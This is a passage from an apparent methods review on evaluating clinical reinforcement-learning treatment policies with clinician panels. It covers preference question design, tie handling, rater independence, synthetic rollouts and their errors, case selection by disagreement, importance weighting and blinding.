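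"Which would you give?" is more concrete and resembles the question in Pace and colleagues' published sample, but it can also lead clinicians to answer from habit. A clinician may suspect that less fluid would be better and still give the usual amount, because colleagues expect it or it is easier to defend if the patient gets worse. This probably favours behaviour cloning, which recommends the usual treatment by design.

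Researchers can instead ask what outcome the rater expects. Desman and colleagues asked, "How much risk for hypoglycemia does this regimen put the patient at?", with answers from 1 for very high risk to 5 for minimal risk. Hypoglycaemia is dangerously low blood glucose, here below 70 mg/dL. They asked separately how well the regimen would bring glucose into an acceptable range. It makes sense to separate the two questions because, for a patient with high glucose, a regimen with no insulin would score well on the first and badly on the second. Answers about outcomes are also easier to check than preferences. If raters expect hypoglycaemia under a regimen close to what the patient received, researchers can look up whether it occurred.

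The third question was how acceptable the regimen would be in clinical practice, from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable. A panel needs a question like this because a choice between two treatments produces a winner even when both are dangerous. Suppose a patient's glucose is 75 mg/dL and falling, so any more insulin could cause harm. One policy recommends 4 units for the next hour and the other recommends 8. If ten clinicians must choose, all ten will probably choose 4 units, and the first policy will score 100%.

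The formula that Tan and colleagues used to learn from pairs shows why more ratings would not fix this. If u_A and u_B are how good a rater considers treatments A and B, the probability of choosing A can be rewritten as

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

The rater's choice depends only on the difference between u_A and u_B. The rater chooses A 73% of the time whether the values are 2 and 1 or −5 and −6, even though both treatments are terrible in the second case. A forced choice can therefore rank policies but can't show whether any of them is good enough to use.

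Liu and colleagues' panel produced a similar result. The specialists chose the imitation-trained model most often in the three-way choice, but they also found irrelevant or wrong information in 18.5% of its responses, compared with 15% for the reinforcement-trained model. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither model is ready for clinical use, which the preferences alone would not have shown.

### Forced choices, ties and ratings

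A forced choice is quick and makes raters state even a slight preference, but raters with no preference must guess or fall back on a habit, such as choosing the lower dose. A tie option avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on how researchers count the ties. For example, CLARITY's percentages correspond to 24 ties, 14 preferences for CLARITY and 2 for the physicians.

| How ties count | CLARITY's score | Physicians' score |
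|---|---|---|
| As a failure to win | 14 of 40 (35%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| As half a win for each | 26 of 40 (65%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Not at all | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| As a success for each | 38 of 40 (95%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

Ding and colleagues emphasise that CLARITY's regimens were at least as good as the physicians' in 95% of cases, but the physicians' regimens were also at least as good as CLARITY's in 65%. Dropping the ties would have made CLARITY appear to win seven times out of eight and hidden that the experts usually saw no difference that mattered. If the experts had been forced to choose, CLARITY could have scored anything from 35% to 95%, depending on how they broke the ties.

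The meaning of the 24 ties is also unclear. Ding and colleagues don't say that they excluded cases in which CLARITY recommended the same regimen as the physicians, which would automatically be ties. They also don't say how they combined the two experts' answers. If one expert preferred CLARITY and the other saw no difference, the case could reasonably go in either group. Researchers can avoid both problems by leaving out identical recommendations and reporting each expert's answers separately.

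Ties are also ambiguous, because the two treatments can be equally good or equally bad. *ResidencyRL* treats the high rate of ties on safety as reassuring evidence that both versions rarely made obvious safety errors. The comparison can't establish this, because two equally unsafe plans would also have tied. In a separate automated test on deliberately difficult cases, the trained version recommended something contraindicated 16.5% of the time and the untrained version 21.5%.

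A strength scale records how much better one option is. ResidencyRL gave clinicians five answers, from one version being much better to the other being much better, and scored them from −2 to +2. The average for overall impression was 1.21. With 85 wins, 10 losses and 2 ties, the clinicians must have called the trained version "much better" in at least 42 of the wins. The average for safety was 0.53, which implies 13 to 16 such answers among 41 wins. The safety advantage was therefore weaker as well as less frequent, although clinicians may differ in where they draw the line between "slightly better" and "much better".

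With absolute ratings, raters judge each treatment separately, as they did in Desman and colleagues' study. These ratings can show that both options are bad, and they let researchers compare many sources without pairing each with every other. But some raters are stricter than others. If a strict rater sees more of one policy's recommendations, that policy will look worse, so each rater should judge every policy about equally often.

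Researchers who want to show that a policy is as good as clinicians should also decide in advance how much worse it could be and still count as equivalent. Streiffer and colleagues set this margin at one additional problem per visit. The model passed on diagnoses, where its lists averaged 0.31 more problems than the real ones (90% interval 0.09 to 0.53), but failed on orders, where the difference was 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6). The margin was generous for diagnoses, since the real clinicians' lists had a median of one problem and an extra one would roughly double that, but readers can see the margin and judge it for themselves. Desman and colleagues set no such margin when they compared GLUCOSE's distance from the reference with the senior intensivists'. They found no statistically significant difference, but with so few patients they could easily have missed a real one.

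For a small panel, the most practical design is probably to ask raters which treatment they prefer, with ties allowed, and then whether each treatment is acceptable. The acceptability question takes a few seconds to answer and separates a choice between two acceptable treatments from a choice between two unacceptable ones.

### The raters

Raters should be clinicians who make the decision in question as part of their work. Desman and colleagues used endocrinologists to set the reference but intensivists for the final ratings, because intensivists often have to make quick decisions about glucose after heart surgery. The choice matters because the two specialties may have different standards. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* compares ChatGPT's recommendations for gynaecological cancers with those of a tumour board, a meeting at which several specialties agree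 on a plan. Both raters were medical oncologists, which the paper notes as a limitation. They may have been better able to judge chemotherapy than surgery.

Seniority matters for both the raters and the clinicians researchers compare the policy with. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that another insulin policy did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians in a blinded review. This result is useful if junior doctors usually set the doses, but it doesn't show that the policy would improve on a specialist's care. Senior raters have seen more patients and probably more rare complications, but they may be more attached to established practice. If researchers recruit raters with several levels of experience and publish the results for each level, readers can check whether approval depends on seniority.

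Independence from the developers is harder to achieve because the clinicians who are easiest to recruit are often already on the project. Liu and colleagues' two raters are both co-authors. In the GLUCOSE study, the initials of all ten clinicians who proposed or rated doses match names on the author list. Blinding reduces the risk of favouritism, but raters who helped design a policy may still approve of its recommendations because they share the assumptions about good treatment built into it. Payment can attract clinicians who have no other interest in the project. Streiffer and colleagues paid each of their ten reviewers $1,000, or $12.50 per visit.

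Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues' study shows how dependence can undermine an otherwise careful procedure. A single physiotherapist judged the system's choice of the next game in 72 cases, half from real sessions with three healthy volunteers and half partly synthetic. In each case, the physiotherapist first chose whether to keep the game, switch to a similar one, move up a category or move down. The researchers then revealed the system's choice and asked whether the physiotherapist agreed with it. The physiotherapist agreed in 63 cases (87.5%).

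It is a good idea for raters to write down their own choice of treatment before they see the options. This prevents them from adopting a recommendation just because they have seen it, and gives researchers something to compare with both options. In the insulin example, a rater who had already written down a dose of zero would show that neither 4 nor 8 units was right, even if the only other question was which was better. The drawback is that raters may then favour the option closer to their own plan when they might otherwise have recognised that the other was better.

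In this case, however, the physiotherapist had helped set the priorities in the reward function and had examined the finished policy before judging the cases. High agreement was therefore likely, and it is weak evidence of what an independent physiotherapist would think. The 87.5% is also ambiguous, because a rater can choose one action and then agree that another is reasonable. Researchers who use this procedure should report both how often the rater's first choice matched the system's and how often the rater accepted the system's choice afterwards.

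A rater's personal habit can determine the whole result if there is only one rater, but it can affect only half the ratings if there are two and a tenth if there are ten. Streiffer and colleagues divided 800 visits among ten clinicians, with one clinician per visit, so they covered many patients but couldn't measure how often two clinicians would disagree about the same one. Liu and colleagues had both raters judge all 100 cases and found that agreement between them was marginal, which is why they call their findings exploratory. A compromise is to give every rater the same 20 or so cases and divide the rest among them.

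## Making synthetic trajectories and selecting cases by disagreement

After choosing a comparator, a question and raters, researchers need cases. A panel of clinicians has time to judge perhaps a few dozen, and the two policies will recommend the same treatment for many patients. Researchers therefore produce a large pool of patient states and pick a small number to show the panel. Both steps affect what the final preference percentage means.

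### Where the cases come from

The simplest source of cases is real patient records. Researchers show a panel a patient's chart up to some hour and ask about the next treatment. The bedside clinicians chose every earlier treatment, and the patient's responses are real. The record can't show what a different treatment would have done, but the panel doesn't need that information if it judges only the next decision.

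A hand-built simulator calculates the patient's next state from rules or equations that experts wrote. The sepsis simulator that Pace and colleagues used tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and allows any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They generated records by running a policy that had access to each patient's diabetes status, with treatments chosen at random a tenth of the time. Researchers can run any policy in a simulator like this and watch the outcome, but the simulated patients have only the problems and responses that the builders included.

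A learned dynamics model instead estimates patients' responses from records. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes such a model for sepsis. The model takes the patient's current state and a possible treatment, and returns probabilities for the next state and for clinical outcomes. Researchers simulate a patient's whole course, called a *rollout*, by repeatedly picking a treatment and drawing the next state from these probabilities.

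A person or a model has to choose the treatments during a rollout. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records from eight hospitals, with each measurement or drug written as a code in a long sequence. To simulate a treatment, they insert its code and the model generates the codes that follow. These can include other treatments, so a simulation of one drug also depends on the model's predictions of what else clinicians would give.

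The choice matters because earlier treatments affect which patients reach the decision and in what condition. If behaviour cloning chooses those treatments, the simulated patients arrive in roughly the condition that ordinary care would have left them in. If the learned policy chooses the treatments and gives little fluid, the raters will see patients who have already had little fluid. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention Granularity Matters*, simulated only one hour ahead to avoid having to decide which treatments came next.

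Pace and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing values at random, but they don't say whether they drew the variables independently. If they did, the cases would contain too many odd combinations. Suppose low blood pressure and high lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, each occur in 10% of recorded hours, and occur together in 5%. Half of the real patients with low blood pressure then have high lactate, but only a tenth of the synthetic ones would. A clinician would find many of these patients puzzling, and the policies would recommend treatment for patients unlike those in their training data.

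Treatments have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues examined 945,707 patient-hours and found groups of treatment details that always appear together, such as twenty settings of a dialysis machine. Some entries are also calculated from others. If researchers change a patient's norepinephrine dose but not the recorded total vasopressor dose, the chart becomes inconsistent. They need to change grouped details together and recalculate the totals.

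### How errors grow during a rollout

A rollout uses each prediction as the input for the next one, so a small error early on can become a large one later. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at every step, and each step multiplies the error already present by at most L. The error after H steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon\left(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

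*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives an approximate version of this bound. For a blood pressure error of 1 mmHg per step over 20 steps, the bound is about 9 mmHg if L is 0.9, 20 mmHg if L is 1, and 57 mmHg if L is 1.1. A value below 1 describes a patient whose body corrects small deviations. Patients in shock probably correct them less well, and a panel on vasopressors most needs to include these patients.

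A better model may help less than one would hope. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, compared how the system, the data and the training affect long-run errors, and found that the system's own dynamics mattered most. The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends starting them from many points along real trajectories. For a panel, this could mean simulating two or three hours from a point ten hours into a real patient's stay, instead of the whole stay from admission.

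Using the learned policy to choose treatments can make the errors worse. If researchers trained the policy inside the same model, it will tend to choose treatments whose benefits the model overestimates, much as ordinary offline learning selects actions with inflated values. Its rollouts will then lead to states where the model predicts outcomes that are too good.

### False recoveries

A model can fit its records perfectly and still be wrong about a treatment's effect. In the earlier example of 200 invented patients, 82 of the 100 who received the lower vasopressor dose survived, so a dynamics model fitted to those records would have 82% of simulated patients survive on that dose. The records didn't identify the sicker patients, of whom only 50% would survive on the lower dose. If researchers start simulations from one of these sicker patients and give the lower dose, 82% of the simulations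 will still end in survival.

*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that differences between predicted trajectories may reflect this kind of bias and not the effects of treatment. It compares a rollout to the g-formula, a method epidemiologists use to estimate the results of a treatment strategy. For a single decision, the formula is

$$P(y\mid \text{everyone receives } a)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(y\mid s,a)$$

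where y is an outcome. A rollout calculates the right-hand side by drawing a state, applying the treatment and drawing an outcome. The two sides are equal only if the state s includes every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and the dynamics model used to train it, and found a false recovery in the simulations. One patient had collapsed with pneumonia and a large lung tumour, and died soon after choosing comfort care. When the researchers simulated this patient's course under the learned policy five times from the same starting state, the patient was alive after 90 days every time. The policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors, which could not have cured the cancer, and the model's description of the patient apparently included too little about it.

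Clinicians shown the simulated result of each treatment would have seen this patient recover. It is safer to stop the case at the decision and let them form their own expectations.

### Checking that a course looks real

Researchers can ask clinicians whether synthetic trajectories are plausible, as Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *InterGenEHR+* for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A clinician describes a scenario, such as a falling platelet count, and a generative model fills in the rest of the patient's 35 variables over time. Four clinicians rated trajectories for ten scenarios on five questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.10 for clinical plausibility and 4.20 for physiological possibility, but 3.68 for agreement with the requested scenario.

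Any two clinicians gave the same score 38% to 53% of the time, depending on the question, and came within one point of each other 87% to 93% of the time. Raters could reach the second range without looking at the cases. Suppose each rater randomly gives a 3 in 20% of cases, a 4 in 55% and a 5 in 25%, for an average of 4.05. Two raters then match exactly with probability 0.20² + 0.55² + 0.25², or about 40%, and differ by more than a point only when one gives a 3 and the other a 5, which happens 10% of the time. The real ratings suggest that the clinicians found the courses broadly plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence that the clinicians could tell a better course from a worse one. The clinicians also rated only generated courses, so the 4.10 can't be compared with a score for real patients.

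Automatic checks can find differences that people miss. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to tell real courses from generated ones. It was right 69% of the time on average for the type of generator that the clinicians rated, against 50% for guessing. They also tested generated values at a single moment against known physiological equations, such as the one linking blood acidity to bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. Generated values don't need to fit the equation perfectly, because real records missed it by an average of 0.083 pH units due to measurement and recording errors. The best generator missed it by 0.087.

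### Checking the response to treatment

None of these checks tests whether a patient would respond to a treatment as the model predicts. A model could learn that patients on high vasopressor doses tend to have low blood pressure, and produce believable charts from that pattern. If a policy then raised a patient's dose and the model lowered their blood pressure in response, the chart might look just as believable, even though vasopressors raise blood pressure.

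A model may also make almost no use of treatment data and still predict well. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on records of 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Models trained with the fluid and vasopressor doses given in those hours predicted hardly any better than models trained without them. When the researchers replaced the true doses with zeros or randomly shuffled doses, the errors varied by less than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the severity scores and less than 0.1 for the third.

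Separate models predicted the doses poorly, especially for fluids. This counts against the explanation that the dose adds no information because clinicians give much the same dose to every patient in a given state. Park and colleagues think the doses may have varied within a range that made little difference to patients, or the simulation models may never have learned to use them properly. Either way, a low prediction error does not show that a simulator responds correctly to treatment. If it barely responds, two very different policies will produce nearly the same simulated trajectory.

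Researchers can measure how strongly a model responds to a treatment by changing that treatment and holding everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues did this at 1,019 points where patients started on a ventilator. Changing the oxygen setting alone moved the model's internal representation of the next hour by about 3%, while changing the whole group of settings moved it by about 5%. They point out that a larger response does not show that the prediction is correct.

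Clinicians can at least judge whether the response goes in the expected direction. *Physiology as Topology* (Liang and Chen, 2026) describes PhysioCircuit, a system in which a language model represents each organ and experts specify how the organs affect one another. The researchers prepared 78 pairs of cases that differed in a single mechanism, such as whether bile was flowing back and injuring the stomach. Three blinded clinicians judged which way the affected organ should change and how soon. At least two of them agreed on 78.2% of the pairs, and PhysioCircuit matched their answer on 91.8% of those, or about 72% of all pairs. Where different processes pushed the patient in different directions, the clinicians reached a majority on only 63.3%. This kind of check tests the simulator against clinicians' expectations, which often differ for the hardest cases.

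Patient records can show that a simulator is wrong without relying on opinion. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a simulator "interventionally correct" if it produces the same distribution of outcomes that real patients would have under every possible sequence of treatments. But they show that even an unlimited supply of ordinary records can't establish this without a further assumption, such as the absence of hidden confounding.

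Of the 200 invented patients, for example, 100 received the lower dose, and 82 of those survived. The other 100 could all have died or all have survived on that dose, so if everyone had received it, between 82 and 182 of the 200 (41% to 91%) would have survived. A simulator that predicts 95% survival must be wrong, but the confounded model's prediction of 82% passes the test even though the true figure is 70%. Cornish and colleagues extend this reasoning to sequences of treatments and apply it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a hand-built model of the human body, using records of patients with sepsis.

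Researchers still lack widely accepted ways to evaluate simulations of treatment effects, according to *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026), which simulates changes to a few patient characteristics but leaves out treatment choices. For now, the best case to show a rater is probably a real history that ends at the decision, with a short simulated stretch if the researchers need one.

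### Finding the disagreements

With a pool of candidate states in hand, researchers can select cases as follows.

1. Run both policies on every state and record what each recommends.
2. Score how far apart the two recommendations are, and set aside the states where they are identical.
3. Group states that are nearly the same, such as consecutive hours of one stable patient, and keep one state from each group along with the size of the group.
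4. Give each remaining state a probability of selection, draw the cases at random, and keep a record of the probabilities.

The simplest score is whether the recommended treatments differ at all. This suits policies like those in the Delphic study, which only decide whether to give fluids and whether to give vasopressors. For policies that choose doses, it treats a trivial difference like a dangerous one. Dose distance avoids this. If the policies recommend fluid volumes f₁ and f₂ and vasopressor rates v₁ and v₂, a reasonable measure is

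$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sigma_f}\right)^2+\left(\frac{v_1-v_2}{\sigma_v}\right)^2}$$

where σ_f and σ_v are the standard deviations of the recorded doses. Dividing by them stops the millilitres of fluid from swamping the much smaller numbers used for vasopressors.

A third option is to select cases by the value gap, which is the difference between the learned policy's estimated value for its own recommendation and its estimate for the comparator's. This should pick out decisions that matter to the patient, but the estimates may be wrong, and the largest gaps will often occur where the learned policy has most overestimated its own choice. Cases with large gaps are therefore useful for finding faults in the learned policy, though they are a poor basis for a fair comparison.

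Researchers who want to train a policy on clinicians' preferences choose cases differently. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule that picks the two recorded trajectories on which plausible reward functions disagree most about what the clinician will prefer. It also proposes asking about rollouts simulated with a learned model, then penalising states where the records or preferences leave uncertainty when training the final policy. Because these rules aim to learn as much as possible from each answer, the share of answers that favour one policy is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary patients.

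### Disagreement summaries

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a selection method to help people compare two game-playing agents. One agent plays the game, and at every state the algorithm checks what the other would have done. When the two differ, the algorithm lets the second agent continue for a few steps, records the result, and returns to the point of disagreement. It then repeats the process with the roles swapped, because the agent in control determines which situations come up. Researchers who use rollouts to find cases for a clinical panel should also swap the roles, or all the cases will come from situations that one policy produces.

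The algorithm ranks disagreements by where they lead. If V(s) is the sum of the two agents' own estimates of how good state s is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the importance of a disagreement is

$$\left|V(s^{L}_{+h})-V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

where the two states are the ones that the leading agent and the disagreeing agent reach after h steps. Two cars that overtake on different sides and end up in the same place would score close to zero. So might two policies that give the same fluid an hour apart. The algorithm also drops clips that begin or end in the same state as another clip, or that share more than a few states with it.

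In the first of two studies, 74 online participants watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and tried to pick the better agent in each pair. One group saw clips of the agents disagreeing, while the other saw clips that an older method had chosen for each agent separately. The first group did significantly better on all three pairs. But it also saw both agents on screen at once, while the other group saw them in separate videos, so some of the benefit may have come from the display.

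The second study had mixed results. Its 45 participants compared agents driving on a motorway and said which traits each agent favoured, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips were significantly better for one pair of agents, mainly because the older method happened to pick clips of one agent that all showed it in the same lane. For the other pair, they did somewhat worse on one question because they happened to show a careful driver speeding along an empty lane. Amitai and Amir used only five clips per summary, and a panel with nine cases per condition could easily be misleading in the same way. The participants also had an advantage over clinicians because they could watch what happened after each decision.

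### Trajectory inspection

Ji and colleagues used two rules to select cases that could expose faults in the AI Clinician's design. The first selects states in which the policy recommends a treatment that clinicians gave at most 1% of the time. The second selects patients for whom the model predicts a much better outcome than the recorded one. They found the patient with lung cancer this way.

The first rule found 15 states. The researchers looked closely at one that occurred 632 times in the training data.

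| | Clinicians' most common treatment | Policy's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 30 mL | 848 mL |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0 | 0.13 |
| Times given | 161 | 6 |
| Survived | 148 (92%) | 6 (100%) |

The policy chose the aggressive treatment because all six patients who received it had survived, which is very little evidence. If the true survival rate were the same 92%, all six would survive about 60% of the time (0.92 to the sixth power). Even if the true rate were only 70%, all six would survive about 12% of the time. The AI Clinician's developers had excluded treatments that occurred fewer than five times in a state, so this one, with six occurrences, was narrowly included.

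The researchers then read the medical notes of a patient who had passed through this state while recovering well from heart bypass surgery. The patient had already come off most of the fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both, which could have caused fluid to build up in the lungs. In the simulated courses, the vasopressors hardly changed the patient's blood pressure over the next four hours, although they had clearly raised it in the real record.

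One patient doesn't prove that a policy is faulty, so Ji and colleagues checked the full dataset to see how common the problem was. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, the recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 examples, compared with 154.5 for the treatment clinicians usually gave. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose. The 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the training data.

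They traced two more faults to the way the developers prepared the records. The developers cut every stay off after 20 four-hour steps and then recorded whether the patient was alive at 90 days, as if the stay had ended there. Fitting these artificial endings made the model overestimate the chance that a stay would end at any earlier step. Some simulated patients left intensive care within four hours. Many also left while still on vasopressors, which clinicians normally withdraw first. This happened in 52.8% of the rollouts that ended with a surviving patient's discharge but only 4.9% of the corresponding records.

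A blinded panel would probably not have uncovered these causes. Its raters would have seen the policy's recommendation beside another one on a short chart, and could at most have rejected it. Ji and colleagues had the full notes, knew which treatment the policy had recommended, and could check their suspicions against the data. But they deliberately looked for the worst cases, so their findings don't show how often clinicians would prefer the policy to ordinary care. It makes sense to inspect trajectories first, fix any problems found, and then run a panel on cases drawn by a different rule.

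### From the chosen cases to all cases

If two policies recommend different treatments in 10% of states, and raters favour the new policy in 70% of those, then raters favour the new policy in 7% of all states (0.10 × 0.70) and the other policy in 3%. The net gain is 4 percentage points. In general, it is d(2p − 1), where d is the share of states in which the policies differ and p is the share of those in which raters favour the new one.

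Pace and colleagues don't report d for the Delphic policy and behaviour cloning, but their other figures limit its range. With all 14 variables hidden, the Delphic policy departed from the doctors' choices in 35.2% of test decisions and cloning in 19.7%. The two policies therefore differed from each other in at least 15.5% of decisions (the difference between the figures) and at most 54.9% (their sum). If clinicians had preferred the Delphic policy in 58% of the decisions where the two differed, the net gain would have been between about 2.5 and 8.8 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the panel's patients were synthetic and may not have resembled the patients in the test records.

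The share of states in which the policies disagree can also differ from the share of patients affected. If each patient has 20 hourly decisions and the policies differ in 10% of them overall, the disagreements could all occur in one patient in ten. If they occurred independently across decisions, 88% of patients would have at least one. Researchers should report both shares, since a hospital would want to know how many patients a new policy would affect.

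The calculation works only if the chosen cases represent all the disagreements. The next table describes 1,000 invented states, 100 of which produce a disagreement.

| Size of disagreement | States | Raters favour the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Small | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) |

Here the new policy makes many small improvements and a few large mistakes. If researchers show only the 20 largest disagreements, the new policy will score 30%. Multiplying by 10%, they would then estimate that raters would prefer it in 3% of all states and disfavour it in 7%, when the true figures are 7% and 3%. With a different pair of policies, selecting cases this way could make a harmful policy look good.

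Large disagreements still deserve extra attention, because more is at stake for the patient. Researchers can include more of them and correct for it afterwards, provided they know each state's probability of selection. If q_i is that probability for case i, and y_i is 1 when the rater favours the new policy and 0 otherwise, the corrected preference is

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i y_i/q_i}{\sum_i 1/q_i}$$

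Weighting each case by the number of cases it stands for is the same idea as the importance weights used in off-policy evaluation. Suppose researchers show clinicians all 20 large disagreements and a random quarter of the 80 small ones. On average, clinicians prefer the new policy in 6 of the large ones and 16 of the small ones, so the raw score is 22 out of 40, or 55%. Each small case stands for four, so the corrected score is (6 + 16 × 4) / (20 + 20 × 4), or 70%. If researchers have merged near-duplicates, they should also multiply each case's weight by the number of states it represents.

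With the correction, a few ratings with large weights can dominate the result. In this example, the formula for effective sample size used earlier for importance sampling gives about 29 cases instead of 40. The correction also can't recover raters' preferences for states that had no chance of selection, which include all small disagreements if researchers exclude them. And the corrected figure applies only to the pool the cases came from, so if that pool contains too few patients in shock, the figure will be wrong for a real ward.

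### Errors that both policies make

Selecting cases by disagreement also excludes states where the policies agree. This is reasonable for measuring preference, since a choice between two identical treatments would be a tie, but both policies may be wrong in those states. Suppose that in 45 of the 900 states where they agree, both withhold a vasopressor from a patient who needs one. The raters will never see these patients, so they could prefer the new policy in every case they review even though it makes this serious mistake in 4.5% of all states.

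Shared errors are likely when both policies learn from the same records. In the Delphic study, Pace and colleagues hid the same variables from every policy in a given condition, so when age was hidden, none could account for it directly. If the clinicians in the records often gave too much fluid, a clone will copy the habit, and a policy trained with CQL may keep it because the records contain few examples of anything else. When one policy recommends far too much fluid and the other somewhat too much, the raters still see the case, but a forced choice records only that they preferred the smaller dose.

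Researchers can look for shared errors by adding a random sample of the states where the policies agree. They ask raters whether the single recommendation in each state is acceptable, and report these answers separately from the preferences. This will still miss any mistake the raters would make themselves.

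## Hiding the source of each recommendation and ordering the pairs

After choosing the cases, researchers have to present the recommendations so that raters judge only the treatments. They hide where each recommendation came from and arrange each pair so that a habit such as picking the option on the left doesn't favor either policy.

### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Clinicians sometimes rate the same advice differently depending on who they think gave it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when they thought a radiologist had given it, and about one point higher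 when it was correct. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine showed no clear preference for either source.

The same team didn't find this effect again in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). All the advice in that study was correct, and the label changed the average rating by about 0.03 points, well within chance. The abstract nevertheless says that physicians rated AI advice higher.

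In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked physicians to rate answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Three physicians who knew the sources rated the AI answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Ratings from six who didn't know the sources showed no significant difference between the AI and doctors' answers. But the researchers didn't assign physicians to the groups at random, and the three had already rated the AI answers once, so the groups' ratings may have differed for reasons other than knowing the sources.

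Labels may matter for doses too. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs for a series of patients. Seeing an AI suggestion significantly changed their doses, but seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. The effect of a label varies too much between studies for researchers to correct for it reliably afterwards, so it is safer to hide the source.

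Blinding also guards against loyalty to colleagues. The two oncologists in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* scored plans from ChatGPT and from the tumour board at their own university, and they might have favoured the board if they had known which plans were the board's. In the Delphic panel, both options came from algorithms, so a dislike of machines would have counted against both, and the researchers mainly had to hide which option imitated doctors.

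Blinding can't remove a preference for familiar treatment, because raters have to see the treatment. Clinicians differ in which treatments are familiar to them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians with identical information about a patient prescribed widely varying doses of fluid and vasopressor. Recruiting raters from several hospitals at least keeps the result from depending on one hospital's habits.

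### What to hide

Researchers should hide four things from raters:

- which policy made each recommendation
- the treatment the patient actually received
- what happened to the patient afterwards
- what the researchers expect to find.

The recorded treatment can reveal the source of a recommendation even when it isn't one of the options. A clone's recommendation will usually be closer to the recorded dose, so a rater who sees that dose can often work out which option is the clone's. This is another reason to end the chart just before the decision. A later chart from the same patient can also reveal what the doctors did earlier, so it is best to show each rater only one decision per patient.

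A rater who knows that the patient died may blame the treatment, even if it was the best choice at the time. When one of the options is the treatment the patient received, this knowledge affects that option's rating much more than the other's.

The researchers' expectations are harder to hide, because participants need to know roughly what they are agreeing to. The letter to Delphic raters mentioned agreement with doctors, and some raters may have read this as a request to pick what a doctor would do, which would favour cloning. A more neutral approach is to tell raters that the study compares several sources but not which is which, as in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of written answers about end-of-life care.

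*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026) used a cover story instead. Three psychologists rated 90 plans for exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face situations they fear. GPT-5 had written 72 of the plans and specialists had written 18, but the researchers told the raters that trainees had written them all. This kept the raters' opinions about AI out of the ratings, but people may judge trainees leniently. At least 95% of the ratings on every scale were 4 or 5 out of 5, which made it hard to tell good plans from very good ones. Leniency may explain these high ratings, or the plans may simply have been good.

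### How a recommendation gives away its source

Reviewers may still be able to guess the source of an unlabeled recommendation if it looks different from the others. In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* (Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers scored five recommendations in shuffled order for each of 27 patients. Four came from chatbots, and one described the treatment the patient had received. The chatbots had to answer under seven fixed headings, and an oncologist rewrote the real decision under the same headings.

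The reviewers still had some clues to each recommendation's source. They knew that exactly one recommendation in each set was real, so they could look for the odd one out. The hospital's notes didn't cover three of the headings, such as acceptable alternatives, so the oncologist had to fill them in afterwards. Average length ranged from 80 words for one chatbot to 126 for another. The second reviewer also worked at the hospital that had treated the patients and might have recognised its usual practice. The first reviewer's average scores for the five sources were all between 4.37 and 4.52 out of 5, so there is no sign that these clues produced a strong preference. But the clues could still have hidden a preference, for instance if a reviewer scored a plan generously because it looked like a colleague's.

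The tumour-board comparison may have revealed more about the source of each plan. ChatGPT had to set out a treatment plan, its rationale, alternatives, genetic testing and a follow-up schedule. The paper doesn't report that the researchers put the board's plans into the same layout or shuffled the order. If they did neither, the raters could have learned to recognise ChatGPT's plans after a few cases. The raters gave the board about 94% of the maximum score and ChatGPT about 90%, and a small bias could account for some of that difference.

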